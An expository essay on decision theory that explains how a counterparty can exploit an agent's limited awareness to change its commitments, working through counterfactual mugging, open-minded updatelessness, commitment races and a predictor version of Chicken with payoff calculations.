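# Manipulating what an agent is aware of in order to change its commitments

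## Commitment, unawareness and changing a policy

An agent that commits to a plan can allow only for the possibilities it has thought of. When it later thinks of another, it may have good reason to change the plan. Anyone who would benefit from the change therefore has a reason to bring the possibility up, while anyone who benefits from the current plan has a reason not to mention it. Economists have studied parts of this problem in work on contracts and disclosure, and philosophers in work on belief revision. Decision theorists came to it by studying agents that predict one another, and *Open-minded updatelessness* (Macé, Clifton and Kollin, 2023) supplied much of the vocabulary. The counterparty is the other player, whose interests may differ from the agent's and who may influence what the agent thinks of.

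### Why commit at all

A policy specifies what the agent will do in every situation it might face. A simple example is "Pay if the goods arrive intact, otherwise send them back." To compare policies, the agent needs probabilities for those situations. Its prior is the set of probabilities it assigns before taking any observation into account. A policy is ex ante optimal if it has the highest expected payoff under the prior.

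If nobody else takes notice of an agent's plans, the agent gains nothing by committing to one, because it can wait, see what happens and then do whatever looks best. Commitment can help when somebody predicts what the agent will do. A blackmailer who expects the victim to pay has a reason to send the letter, while one who expects a refusal usually doesn't. A firm policy of refusing therefore reduces the number of letters sent, even though refusing may be the worse choice once a letter has arrived.

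The standard illustration comes from Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). A reliable and honest predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $100. On tails, it gives the agent $1,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. (Nesov's version has a $10,000 prize and swaps heads and tails.) The agent hears of the game only after the coin has landed heads. Under the prior probabilities, a policy of paying is worth ½ × $1,000 − ½ × $100 = $450, and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. But the agent can no longer win the $1,000, so paying now just costs it $100.

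An updateless agent follows the policy that was best by its prior, even after observations that would make another act look better, so it hands over the money. The agent sees how the coin landed, and its policy can prescribe different acts for heads and tails, but it still includes the tails branch in the sum when it compares policies. Many people find this absurd because the game never repeats and the agent gets nothing for paying. The usual reply is that anyone who would have wanted, before the toss, to be the sort of agent that pays should pay when asked.

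The reply depends entirely on the prior. A commenter on Nesov's post invented a rival predictor, "No-mega", who rewards exactly those agents that would refuse to pay in the coin game. Another commenter calculated when paying is still the better policy. Let p be the probability of meeting No-mega instead of the coin-tosser, and let both offer $1,000. Paying is then worth $450 × (1 − p) and refusing is worth $1,000 × p, so paying is better only while p is below 9/29, or about 31%. An agent that has never thought of No-mega doesn't make this calculation, so it pays and, by its own standards, makes no mistake.

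### Unawareness, uncertainty and probability zero

That agent is unaware of No-mega, rather than uncertain about it. Schipper (2014), in *Unawareness*, describes this condition as a lack of conception, not a lack of information. Under risk, a decision maker can list the relevant contingencies and assign a probability to each. Under ambiguity, the list is complete but the probabilities are hard to settle. Under unawareness, the list is missing some of the relevant contingencies.

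Steele and Stefánsson, in *Beyond Uncertainty*, count an agent as aware of a possibility only if it could factor that possibility into the decision at hand without further evidence or reflection. When Iceland built its first hydropower plant in 1904, the decision-makers were unaware of one of the best reasons for preferring it to imported coal, because climate change did not figure in anyone's planning. Someone who compares careers carefully but forgets about health is also unaware in this sense, though a friend's reminder would be enough to fix this. A counterparty can use either kind of unawareness, so the cause matters less than one might expect.

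Being unaware of a possibility is different from giving it probability zero, though economists have often modelled unawareness that way. As Li (2008) explains in *A Note on Unawareness and Zero Probability*, an agent that gives an event probability zero must have thought of it. It gives the event's negation probability one and will bet against the event. An agent unaware of the event is unaware of its negation too, so it can't bet on either. For example, most insurers in the 1970s were unaware that lead-based paint harms people, rather than having considered the harm and ruled it out.

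The difference also shows up in behaviour. In Li's example, an urn holds red, black and white balls, and Alex is unaware of the red ones. Suppose he thinks black and white are equally likely. If he is unaware of red because he cannot tell it from black, then on learning about red he will realise that his old "black" covered two colours. He might then assign 1/2 to white, 1/3 to black and 1/6 to red. A bet that wins $10 on black, loses $10 on white and is called off on red was fair under his old beliefs, but under his new ones it loses about $1.67 on average. If he had been confusing red with white, the same bet would have become a good one. If he had instead been aware of red but given it a probability of zero, the standard theory would have kept the odds between black and white the same after he learned that red was possible.

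So awareness growth (coming to conceive of a possibility one had not conceived of before) can change an agent's view of things it was already aware of. In the standard models of inconsistent choice, an agent who foresees that its preferences will shift wants to restrict its later choices. Li concludes that an agent who foresees that its awareness will grow would rather act on its later preferences than its current ones, and so has reason to stay flexible. The coin bet, in contrast, gives the agent a reason to commit.

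### Why conditioning cannot do the job

Bayesian agents ordinarily learn by conditioning. When an agent observes some evidence E, its new probability for a hypothesis Z is its old probability for Z and E together, divided by its old probability for E. In an example from the discussion under *Open-minded updatelessness*, an agent has conceived of two hypotheses, X and Y, and is therefore certain that one of them is true. It then thinks of a third, Z, which is incompatible with both. If P(X or Y) = 1, then P(Z and E) is zero for every E, so conditioning always gives Z a probability of zero. Sterkenburg and de Heide (2021) make the general point in *On the truth-convergence of open-minded Bayesianism* that, for a standard Bayesian, a hypothesis that somebody formulates later has a prior and a posterior of zero forever.

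To take Z seriously at all, the agent has to expand the space of possibilities and set a new prior over it. For Steele and Stefánsson, this change to the space distinguishes awareness growth from ordinary learning, which only moves probability around within a given space. The probability calculus doesn't determine how much probability Z should get, and philosophers disagree about the rules that might.

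One precaution is to reserve some probability from the start for "something I haven't thought of", which philosophers call a catch-all hypothesis. When a new hypothesis turns up, the agent takes its prior from the reserve. This works, more or less, for assigning probabilities. Using the reserve to choose a policy is harder, because the agent would have to say how each policy fares if the catch-all is true, and the catch-all doesn't describe any particular world. *Unintended Consequences* (2026), which models agents learning about cause and effect, has the same problem: an agent may suspect that her beliefs are incomplete, but she cannot shift probability onto the missing models without knowing which they are. The paper instead gives her a single number for the value of learning something unforeseeable. An agent also can't just give every coherent hypothesis some probability in advance. Greco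 (2025) argues in *Humility and Complexity* that only an ideally rational, logically omniscient agent could do that.

Macé and colleagues accept that a catch-all can make an agent more cautious about what it commits to. The catch-all does not determine what the agent should do once the vague "something else" has become a specific hypothesis and the commitment is already in place.

### Keeping the policy or revising it

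A closed-minded agent is an updateless agent that keeps its old policy when its awareness grows. An open-minded agent instead adopts the policy it should have chosen at the start, had it been aware of the new possibility.

Suppose that in the coin game the agent has decided to pay, the coin has landed heads, and the agent only then thinks of No-mega. The closed-minded agent pays. The open-minded agent considers what probability it should have given No-mega at the outset, and refuses to pay if that probability is above 9/29. It is still updateless, though with a different prior, because it doesn't use the fact that the coin landed heads or that it is facing the coin-tosser rather than No-mega.

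If an agent doesn't change its policy when it becomes aware of something new, nobody can talk it out of its commitments. Its conduct is consistent over time and easier for others to predict, which is most of what made committing worthwhile. Dagon, a commenter on the LessWrong forum, objected to Macé and colleagues that any mechanism for revoking a commitment loses value in the usual version of Chicken, the game in which two drivers head straight for each other and each wants the other to swerve. But the agent stays bound to a plan it made in ignorance, and sometimes it can't follow that plan at all. If the newly discovered fact is a rule forbidding the act the plan prescribes, the plan gives no guidance, and the agent has to fall back on something else, perhaps the nearest policy it can still carry out.

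The argument for open-mindedness is that if an agent knows its awareness is limited, it has reason to defer to the version of itself that has thought of more. Macé and colleagues therefore deny that an open-minded agent gives up expected value when it revises its policy. The revised policy was better all along according to the prior the agent now thinks it should have had.

Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024), on updateless decision theory (UDT), reaches a similar view from the opposite worry, that a prior may contain too much. Suppose an agent's prior gives a 50% chance of ending up in a world of lizards, who richly reward anyone whose policy is to act on the latest information. If the rewards are large enough, the agent will refuse the coin bet on Earth, and will keep refusing such bets however long it lives there. Demski argues that a reason drawn from the prior need not be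 a good one, and that an agent still working out which prior it endorses should be able to revise the one it has. This weakens the case for a closed mind even when the agent has no new possibilities to consider, because freezing a prior preserves its silly hypotheses as well as its gaps.

### Commitment races

The choice would matter less if agents could put off committing until they had thought of everything relevant. Kokotajlo (2019) explains in *The Commitment Races problem* why they might not wait. He considers agents who choose acts purely for their expected consequences, regardless of how their incentives came about. Such agents yield to credible threats, and they make threats when they expect the other side to yield. In Chicken, the first driver to throw out the steering wheel wins, because the other can then only swerve or crash. Each therefore wants to commit first.

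An agent commits "before" another, largely regardless of clock time, if it does so without having learned, or worked out for itself, what the other has committed to. Thinking about the other agent is therefore risky, because an agent that discovers a commitment will yield to it. The agents would do better as a group if they learned about the world and one another first, but each gains by committing sooner. Kokotajlo thinks going updateless makes the problem worse, because it amounts to making a great many commitments at once.

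The earlier an agent commits, the fewer possibilities it has considered. Kokotajlo imagines two artificial agents that each resolve, after a little thought, to punish bullies severely. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, while the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution (both are standard formulas for dividing a gain). Years later they meet and end up at war. Macé and colleagues similarly warn that an agent that commits early might not have conceived of the ideas of fairness its counterparties hold.

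It is unclear how serious this problem is, and Kokotajlo said he wasn't certain it was a big one. One objection is that any agent clever enough to worry about would see the disaster coming. Kokotajlo answers that the race pushes agents to commit before they are clever in the relevant ways. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025), where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, later proposed a solution in which an agent doesn't simulate the other side until it has made its own commitment. Within days its author reported a potentially fatal flaw and retreated to the narrower claim that the scheme might keep a small overlap between two commitments from escalating into disaster.

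### What a counterparty can do

A counterparty can raise a real possibility, invent one, or withhold one. In an example of withholding from Schipper's survey, a firm is worth $100 a share, but its owner knows of a possible lawsuit that would reduce that by $20. The buyer has not conceived of any lawsuit, and the owner knows this. If the owner says nothing, a buyer whose policy is to pay up to $100 will pay $100 for shares worth $90 on average, assuming the lawsuit has a 50% chance of happening.

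Someone who wants the sale to fail might tell the buyer about the lawsuit. The informant's motives may be bad, but the possibility is real, in the sense that a fully aware buyer would have allowed for it whether or not anyone ever sues. The owner might instead invent a possibility, hinting at a lucrative licensing deal that nobody has ever discussed so that the buyer will go above $100.

An open-minded buyer benefits from the informant because it lowers its ceiling to $90, while a closed-minded buyer would still pay $100. With the licensing deal, the open-minded buyer is the one at risk, and the size of the risk depends on how much weight it gives to a story it has only just heard. When the owner stays silent, the two buyers behave identically because neither has become aware of anything new that would lead it to revise its policy.

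Real possibilities are not always safe to act on, either. Macé and colleagues point out that a counterparty can raise one because of how the agent will respond. The agent's policy change is then right across all the counterparties it might have faced, but a loss against the one it actually faces. They call an agent open to this treatment awareness-growth exploitable, and they accept that an ex ante optimal policy leaves an agent exposed in this way. In the discussion that followed their post, they added that such an agent only gives others an incentive to tell it things it would have wanted to know from the beginning.

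That defence is strongest when the new possibility is real. It is weaker when the agent can't tell a real possibility from an invented one, and it doesn't help against a counterparty who gains by staying silent. Whether revising a policy serves the agent or whoever prompted the revision depends partly on how much weight the new possibility deserves, and partly on whether one adds up the agent's results over every counterparty it might have met or only the one who spoke.

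## A predictor who dares so that the other driver will reconsider

Macé and colleagues show how a counterparty can profit from awareness growth in a version of Chicken where the drivers do not speak. One driver can make the other think of something new only by how he drives.

### The game with full awareness

Alice is driving towards a predictor who knows her whole policy before he moves. He goes first and either swerves or dares (keeps driving straight). Alice sees his move, then chooses between the same two moves. Her payoff is 0 if she dares after he swerves, -1 if she swerves after he dares, and -10 if they crash. If both swerve, she gets slightly less than 0, so she has no reason to swerve once he has. The predictor wants to dare if Alice is going to swerve, but he would rather swerve than crash.

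Suppose Alice waits to see what the predictor does and then picks the better act. If he dares, she swerves, because losing 1 is better than losing 10. The predictor knows this, so he dares. If her policy is instead to dare whatever he does, he swerves, so she loses nothing and never has to go through with the crash her policy includes. He acts first, but in effect Alice's choice comes first, because he responds to his prediction of it.

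That is only true if every driver responds to her policy. A normal type predicts her policy and acts in his own best interest, but a crazy type dares whatever her policy is. Dagon, the commenter who had objected to revocable commitments, thought that adding irrational opponents turned ordinary Chicken into a different game. Macé and colleagues answered that a crazy type need not be irrational, since he might have unusual preferences that make daring always his best choice. Their definition also covers a driver who dares by mistake or because he wrongly predicts that Alice will swerve. In a real negotiation, a crazy type might be someone bound by a principle of fairness that Alice has never heard of.

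Let p be Alice's prior probability that the other driver is crazy. She can't tell the types apart by looking. The only two policies worth comparing are always daring and yielding to a dare, which means daring if he swerves and swerving if he dares.

| Alice's policy | Against the normal type | Against the crazy type | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always dare | He swerves: 0 | They crash: −10 | −10p |
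| Yield to a dare | He dares, she swerves: −1 | He dares, she swerves: −1 | −1 |

Yielding is better when p is above 1/10. That threshold is the loss from yielding divided by the loss from crashing, so the worse the crash, the less likely a crazy opponent has to be for yielding to be better. If the loss from a crash were 1,000 instead of 10, Alice would do better to yield once p passed 1 in 1,000.

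Below the threshold, Alice should always dare, even if the other driver dares too. A normal driver would have swerved, so she can then infer that he is crazy and that daring will cause a crash. She dares anyway, for the same reason that an updateless agent hands over $100 in the coin game.

### When Alice has never thought of a crazy driver

Now suppose Alice starts out aware only of the normal type. As far as she can see, always daring guarantees her 0, so she adopts that policy. If the other driver then dares, he has done something she was certain he wouldn't do. Macé and colleagues assume this is when the possibility of a crazy type occurs to her.

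An ordinary game tree can't represent this, because it assumes that all the players know which moves are possible. *Dynamic Unawareness and Rationalizable Behavior* (Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, 2009) uses several trees for a single game. One tree shows what can really happen, and the others show what a player believes can happen at some point in the game. A player imagines making her later decisions with her current picture of the game, even if that picture is about to change.

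In this framework a history records what Alice is aware of as well as what she has seen. She has three possible histories:

1. She sees the other driver swerve and is aware only of the normal type.
2. She sees him dare and is still aware only of the normal type.
3. She sees him dare and is aware of both types.

A policy specifies an act for each history, and Macé and colleagues write these acts in order, with d for dare and s for swerve. An Alice who never yields has the policy ddd, and one who yields once she has thought of crazy drivers has dds.

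Alice never finds herself in history 2, because any real dare makes her think of the crazy type. She only imagines it while planning, and she plans to dare in it. She has no plan for history 3, because she can't yet conceive of it. Heifetz and colleagues describe a player in this position as not yet "owning" her full strategy. Someone modelling the game from outside can write down what she would do in history 3, but she can't.

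The normal type predicts Alice's act in every history, so he knows her policy better than she does. If he predicts ddd, he swerves, and Alice never thinks of crazy drivers. If he predicts dds, he dares, because he knows that a dare will take her to the history in which she swerves. The dare is enough to make her think of crazy drivers and swerve, so he doesn't have to convince her that he is crazy.

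Realising what the other driver is trying to do doesn't help Alice either. Heifetz and colleagues argue that a player whose opponent makes her aware of something should ask what the opponent is trying to achieve, rather than dismiss it as an accident. Alice can work out that a normal driver who expects her to yield will dare, just as a crazy one will, so the dare doesn't tell her which type she is facing. But the −1 in the table already allows for normal drivers who dare on purpose, so she can suspect that the other driver is exploiting her and still conclude that yielding is the better policy.

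The model assumes, in the normal type's favor, that his dare makes Alice think of exactly the possibility he needs. Macé and colleagues acknowledge that she might instead suspect that the other driver really swerved and that her eyes deceived her, which would give her a reason to keep going. Heifetz and colleagues describe a similar difficulty. A decision maker has to choose between two options on the advice of an expert, who faces a heavy penalty for lying. She is aware of only one state of the world, in which option 0 is right for both of them, and the expert surprises her by recommending option 1. If she then thinks of the true state, she sees that the expert is being honest and helpful, and she takes the advice. But if she thinks of a different state that explains the recommendation equally well, and in which the expert's interests are opposed to hers, she stays with option 0. Someone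 who hopes to exploit awareness growth therefore has to predict what a surprise will bring to mind as well as how the agent will respond.

### What the open-minded criterion tells her to do

The open-minded agent follows a rule that Macé and colleagues call ex ante optimal open-minded updatelessness, or EA-OMU. Each time its awareness grows, the agent adopts the prior it now thinks it should have had at the outset. Among the policies that agree with what it has done so far, it then follows the one that is best by that prior.

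In history 3 Alice has not yet made her move, so both ddd and dds are available. (If she had already thrown out her steering wheel, dds would be unavailable.) She asks what p should have been before the game began. If the answer is above 1/10, she swerves. Otherwise she dares, as a closed-minded Alice would.

This makes her harder to intimidate than an agent that does what looks best at the time. That agent swerves in response to any dare, however rare crazy drivers are, because at that point it would lose 1 by swerving and 10 by daring. If an open-minded Alice thinks of the crazy type and decides that p should have been 0.05, she drives on even when she sees the car coming straight at her. A normal driver can predict this, so he swerves.

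The new prior is strange to construct because Alice must ignore the dare as evidence about the other driver, even though the dare is what made her think of crazy drivers. Kokotajlo, commenting on the post by Macé and colleagues, called the reconstruction "fishy" because it assumes that an agent can remove its empirical evidence while keeping everything it has learned by reasoning. He doubted that the two kinds of evidence are so distinct. The result also depends heavily on the number Alice arrives at. Splitting the probability evenly between the two types would give p = 1/2, five times the threshold, though Macé and colleagues offer that rule only as an unrealistic illustration.

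Another objection, from Dagon, is that Alice can't plan on coming to think that crazy drivers are more likely. Under conservation of expected evidence, a reasoner who expects her probability for something to go up should already have raised it. Macé and colleagues replied that Alice isn't planning on this, because at the start she has no probability for crazy drivers that could go up. She might suspect that her awareness will grow, but this gives her no reason to expect that any particular policy will come to look better.

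The same gap in Alice's early thinking makes it hard to apply a standard defence of updateless agents. In a comment on *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, the decision theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that such an agent never needs to stay ignorant, because it can respond to whatever it learns as its past self would have wanted. But Alice's past self wanted nothing in particular for history 3. EA-OMU instead has her consult a hypothetical past self who had already thought of crazy drivers.

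### Checking whether she is exploitable

Macé and colleagues define awareness-growth exploitability by two conditions that must both hold for some prior and some type of adversary. First, the adversary's best policy makes the agent aware of something new. Second, the policy the agent now considers best has a strictly lower expected payoff against this adversary than the one it considered best before, when the agent evaluates both with its new awareness.

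The normal type meets both conditions if p is above 1/10. His best response to dds is to dare, which makes Alice aware of crazy drivers. She then gets −1 against him with dds, but would have gotten 0 with ddd. The crazy type also makes her aware of something new, but he doesn't exploit her. She gets −1 against him with dds, but would have gotten −10 with ddd, so changing her policy leaves her 9 better off.

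The definition requires only that some prior produce this result, so it applies to Alice's way of choosing policies and not to a particular drive. An Alice with p = 0.05 uses an exploitable criterion, although no normal driver can exploit her at that value. A would-be exploiter therefore has to know which side of 1/10 her new prior will fall on. The predictor in the model always knows this, but a less reliable one might dare, find that she doesn't yield, and crash. He would then count as a crazy type by Macé and colleagues' definition, since he dared because he had wrongly predicted that she would swerve. Failed attempts to exploit open-minded drivers would thus give those drivers a reason to set p higher.

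A rational agent can lose by being ready to learn. I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free evidence can't reduce a rational agent's expected utility, but *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) lists among the conditions of his theorem that the state of the world must not depend on what the agent does. Chicken with a predictor violates this condition because the normal type's move depends on Alice's policy, and he dares only because she is ready to reconsider. Galanis (2015), in *The value of information under unawareness*, shows that information can also harm an unaware agent who faces no opponent. His agent has a correct prior over the events it is aware of but misunderstands what changes in its own awareness reveal, whereas Alice loses to the normal type while reasoning correctly.

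### Why she has to choose

Suppose that after the dare Alice decides she should have set p at 0.2. Always daring then has an expected payoff of 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × (−10) = −2, while yielding has a payoff of −1. Yielding is better by 1 on average because it loses her only 1 against the normal type but saves her 9 against the crazy type.

Over 100 encounters of this kind, 20 of them with crazy drivers, Alice loses 100 in total if she yields and 200 if she always dares. When she yields, 80 of the 100 she loses comes from meetings with normal drivers, who would have swerved if she always dared. Most of her losses therefore come from being exploited, but she still loses less than she would by making herself impossible to exploit.

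Ideally she would dare against the 80 and swerve for the other 20, but she can't because all 100 dare. If she doesn't randomise, she has only two options in history 3. Daring makes her unexploitable, but it isn't ex ante optimal when p is 0.2. Swerving is ex ante optimal, but it rewards the normal type for daring.

Macé and colleagues expect the same conflict outside driving, wherever a counterparty can prompt a change of policy that is bad for the agent in those cases but good over all the cases the agent should have allowed for. An open-minded agent wouldn't make the change if it were bad overall, and nobody would be exploiting the agent if the change were good in every case.

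An agent that cares most about not being exploited can be closed-minded, or open-minded except where a revision would make it exploitable. Both approaches lead to ddd in this game. Macé and colleagues choose ex ante optimality instead, because they think these approaches put too much weight on avoiding exploitation.

The best argument for their choice is that an Alice with the policy ddd would have reason to regret it only when a crazy driver is coming towards her. Normal drivers swerve for her, so they never make her think of crazy ones. When a crazy driver does make her think of them, she believes they were likely enough for yielding to have been the better policy, and she is about to lose 10 by refusing to yield.

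This doesn't oblige an agent to stay open-minded forever. Macé and colleagues think an EA-OMU agent might want to become closed-minded if open-mindedness took too much computation, or if it expected to end up with beliefs or preferences that it doesn't now endorse. It might also want to if others treated closed-minded agents better, for instance because a fixed policy is easier to simulate. Normal drivers do treat a closed-minded Alice better, since they swerve for her. With p at 0.2, that benefit is too small to outweigh the harm she would then suffer from crazy drivers. But if she were still unaware of crazy drivers, and knew only that normal ones might take advantage of any willingness to reconsider, she wouldn't foresee that harm and would have every reason to bind herself. A commenter on *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* made the more general point that closing its mind can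 be an agent's best choice, even by the open-minded criterion, if the agent foresees specific harms from staying open-minded and gives them enough weight.

### Whether full awareness would have helped

Kokotajlo was not satisfied and asked why this kind of exploitability should be less objectionable than the familiar kind, in which someone learns that an agent gives in to threats and therefore threatens it. Macé and colleagues replied that if Alice had been aware of crazy types from the start, she would have wanted to swerve then too, and normal drivers would have taken advantage of that.

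The payoffs support them. When p is 0.2, a fully aware Alice chooses to yield, normal drivers dare, and she loses 1 to each type. An open-minded Alice who thinks of the crazy type only when she sees the dare also loses 1 to each type, so she does no worse for thinking of it late. Anyone who objects to her swerving must also object when a fully aware driver swerves. Macé and colleagues asked whether Kokotajlo really thought that agents should never swerve, however likely crazy opponents were.

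The comparison also shows that the definition of awareness-growth exploitability is narrow. The fully aware Alice isn't exploitable in this sense in this game, since nobody can make her aware of anything new. But normal drivers dare against her for much the same reason, and she loses the same amount to them. If the loss is acceptable in her case, it is hard to see why it should count against open-mindedness.

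But the Alice a normal driver meets has never thought of crazy drivers, and if she is closed-minded, he has to swerve. He therefore benefits from her willingness to reconsider, whether or not a fully aware Alice would have approved of it. Alice makes up for what she loses to him only if she meets crazy drivers often enough.

Dagon's last objection was that the model leaves out the actual proportion of crazy opponents. Alice bases her policy on p, her estimate of that proportion, but her results depend on the true figure. If she sets p at 0.2 and the true proportion is 0.02, she still loses 1 per encounter on average by yielding, when she would have lost only 0.2 by always daring. Dagon would say she gave too much weight to the crazy type. Macé and colleagues weren't sure what "too much" could mean here, because Alice is maximising expected value by the prior she endorses. That is a fair answer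 to whether she is rational, but it doesn't settle whether open-minded drivers will do better than stubborn ones on real roads. They will if crazy drivers make up more than a tenth of the traffic and the open-minded drivers recognise this. They will do worse if crazy drivers are rarer and they overestimate them.

The defence also assumes that the crazy type was the only thing Alice had missed. EA-OMU uses the possibilities she is aware of now, and that list may still be incomplete. Suppose the cars have automatic brakes that would reduce the loss from a crash from 10 to 2, and Alice doesn't know this. With p at 0.2, always daring is worth −0.4 and yielding is worth −1, so a fully aware Alice would always dare. If she has thought of crazy drivers but not of the brakes, she will yield. She can then no longer say that she would have done the same with full awareness, and a normal driver who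 knows about the brakes has no reason to mention them.

Finally, Alice's calculation treats the proportion of crazy drivers, p, as independent of her policy. Dagon remarked that "crazy" could just as well mean "normal, who was able to commit first". If normal drivers can turn themselves into crazy ones, and do so because drivers like Alice yield, then p depends on her policy, and comparing −10p with −1 at a single value of p no longer shows which policy is better.

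## Making a threat in order to change the other side's prior

The normal driver in the last section would have swerved if he had predicted that Alice wouldn't give way. Suppose instead that he locks his steering before he sets off, so that he will dare whatever she does. He doesn't want to crash, but he locks it because drivers like Alice will then have to allow for people with locked steering when they choose a policy, and may choose to yield.

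Kokotajlo, who wrote the original post on commitment races, raised this possibility in the 2023 discussion of open-minded updatelessness. If he is right, open-mindedness reintroduces the commitment races that its proposers were worried about.

### Why the race might come back

Kokotajlo imagines a world in which every agent is open-minded, so its prior keeps changing as it thinks of more possibilities. One agent can therefore influence another's prior by doing something the other had never considered. The second agent expands its prior to include such behaviour, perhaps with high probability, and its best policy under the new prior may be to do what the first agent wants. Agents who anticipate this have a reason to adopt extreme strategies before anyone else does.

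Kokotajlo acknowledged that his argument has a limit, because an updateless agent doesn't let evidence change the prior from which it judges policies. A threat therefore works only if the agent had not already allowed for it. Suppose Alice knows about crazy drivers and gives them a probability of 0.05. A driver who locks his steering and comes at her changes what she believes about him, but her prior stays the same and she drives on. To change what she does, he would have to do something her prior left out. Kokotajlo thought it plausible that this makes a prior harder to influence than ordinary beliefs. He didn't think it removed the whole problem, and he wanted someone to spell out how much it does remove.

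Chicken leaves little room for threats that Alice hasn't already considered, because all that matters to her about a crazy driver is that he dares whatever her policy is. Once she has allowed for such drivers in general, she has already counted both the driver who has locked his steering and the one who has sworn an oath. Negotiators have more room for novelty, because commitments can differ in what they demand. Someone who has allowed for opponents who insist on equal shares may never have thought of one who insists on shares in proportion to need.

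Kokotajlo's other worry applies even if nobody does anything surprising. Agents also extend their priors by reasoning, and they can do this while ignoring observations. An agent that isn't logically omniscient has to build up its hypotheses gradually, so one agent can still work things out before another. Macé and colleagues took him to mean a version of the coin game in which a mathematical proposition replaces the coin. The agent first thinks of the proposition when it learns a proof, and then has to judge how probable the proposition should have seemed without the proof. They agreed that nobody knows how to set such priors, but said that every decision theory that relies on them has the same difficulty. That is true, but it doesn't show that the agents won't race. Kokotajlo granted that an agent who ignores empirical evidence probably does somewhat better than a naive consequentialist.

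### What a threatener gains by being noticed

Macé and colleagues mainly replied with the argument about incentives, that others gain only by telling an open-minded agent what it would have wanted to know from the beginning. Such an agent doesn't change its commitments just because someone has put it in a bad position. The new possibility must also have been likely enough at the outset that a better-informed planner would have planned around it.

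Kokotajlo had also asked how open-mindedness helps, given that agents can still influence one another's awareness. Macé and colleagues answered that they worry about agents who commit on poor priors because those agents think it is dangerous to keep thinking. An open-minded agent can keep thinking, because it judges its commitments by the fuller prior it ends up with. Alice therefore has less reason to hurry. But Kokotajlo was asking about the other driver, who may still do well by committing hastily.

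The reply about incentives also suits some cases better than others. Someone who tells a buyer about a lawsuit is pointing to a risk that exists anyway, whereas a driver who locks his steering creates the risk because he expects Alice to yield. She would certainly have wanted to know about such drivers in advance. But if she had known that they lock their steering because she yields, she would have had a reason not to yield.

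### Threateners who exist only because she yields

Nobody in the discussion worked out how much difference this makes, but it can be calculated from the payoffs of the Chicken game. Alice loses 1 each time she yields, however many drivers have locked their steering. If she always dares, she loses 10 to each driver who dares anyway. Let q be the share of drivers who would. The threshold for yielding is still 1/10, but it now applies to q rather than to the share of crazy drivers she would meet if she yielded.

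For example, suppose 4 drivers in every 100 are crazy regardless, and another 46 lock their steering if and only if they predict that Alice will yield.

| Drivers | Number | Alice's result if she yields | Alice's result if she always dares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crazy whatever she does | 4 | −4 | They crash: −40 |
| Lock their steering only if she yields | 46 | −46 | They swerve: 0 |
| Normal, steering never locked | 50 | −50 | They swerve: 0 |
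| All | 100 | −100 | −40 |

If Alice yields and keeps count, she will find that half the drivers she meets are unable to swerve. If she takes 1/2 as the probability of a crazy driver, she will think that always daring would lose her 500 per 100 encounters, when it would actually lose her 40. The mistake persists because the 46 drivers lock their steering for as long as she yields.

For Alice's purposes those 46 are normal drivers, because they respond to her policy in their own interest. Locking the steering is just a more dramatic way of daring. The general formula that Macé and colleagues use can handle such drivers, since it weights each outcome by its probability on the supposition that Alice follows the policy in question. In their Chicken model, however, chance picks the other driver's type before anyone moves, so the probability of a crazy type can't vary with her policy. If Alice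 uses that model, she should count as crazy only the drivers who would be crazy whatever her policy.

This answers Kokotajlo's argument if the threatener predicts Alice's response before he threatens. If he predicts that she will put q at 4% and drive on, he has no reason to lock his steering. His threat could make her think of locked steering for the first time, but the open-minded rule doesn't let her use the threat as evidence of how common locked steering is. Kokotajlo's argument works only if she assigns the new possibility a high probability, which the rule doesn't require.

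Mistaken predictions weaken the answer. Any of the 46 who wrongly expect Alice to yield will lock their steering and crash into her, so they count toward q. If a fraction e of the 46 make this mistake and the other 50 make no errors, q is 0.04 + 0.46e. This exceeds 1/10 once e is above about 13%, so refusing to yield is the better policy only if other drivers can predict fairly well whether Alice will yield.

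A more serious gap concerns drivers who lock their steering before they know whom they will meet. Suppose the 46 do this because most people on the road yield. Then Alice's policy doesn't affect them, and q is 0.5. She should yield, because always daring would lose her 5 per encounter. If everyone in her position always dared, the 46 would stop locking their steering and each person would lose only 0.4 per encounter, but no single person can bring that about.

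Whether Alice can count on the others depends on how her choice is related to theirs. She can reason as though she were choosing for all of them if they are copies of her running the same program, but she is choosing only for herself if they are strangers with their own habits. The formula that Macé and colleagues give allows different views of what it means to suppose that an agent follows a policy. It can use ordinary conditional probabilities, as evidential decision theory does, or treat the policy as the output of the agent's decision procedure.

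So the race survives among agents who commit without looking, which is where Kokotajlo's original post located it.

### Estimating how many would stay crazy

An open-minded agent therefore needs to know how many of its counterparties would hold out against someone who never yields. Macé and colleagues suggest that Alice could consider the evolutionary processes that might have shaped the other drivers. She would estimate what mix of strategies each process tends to produce, then weight each estimate by how likely she thinks the process is. One hypothesis is that evolution gave the other driver a preference for crashing. They cite Abreu and Sethi (2003) for a model of such a process.

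A rough calculation with the Chicken payoffs shows how selection could preserve a driver who crashes. It is much cruder than a proper bargaining model and is not Abreu and Sethi's own. Suppose the other driver's payoffs mirror Alice's, so that he loses 1 if he swerves, 10 in a crash and nothing if she swerves. Let f be the share of people in Alice's position who always dare. A driver who predicts them perfectly loses f on average, because he swerves for those people and dares against the rest. A crazy driver loses 10f on average, so he never does better than the predictor and does equally well only if everybody yields (f = 0).

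But prediction takes effort. If that effort lowers a predictor's payoff by c per encounter, a crazy driver does better than a predictor when 10f < f + c, or f < c/9, where f is the fraction of people who always dare. With c at 0.09, crazy drivers do better as long as fewer than 1 person in 100 always dares.

When more than a tenth of drivers are crazy, people who always dare do worse than people who yield, so they become rarer. Once people who always dare are rare enough, crazy drivers do better than predictors and become more common, until everyone yields to them. If crazy drivers start out rare and people who always dare start out common, the crazy drivers die out instead. Both outcomes are stable, so an evolutionary argument won't give Alice a single value for q unless she also knows which outcome her population has reached.

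The same payoffs suggest why there might be fewer blind threateners than Kokotajlo feared. Drivers who commit without looking raise q, and once it passes 1/10, Alice yields to everybody, including drivers who never locked anything. Each driver would therefore rather let somebody else do the locking and risk the crash. This is reassuring only where looking takes little effort.

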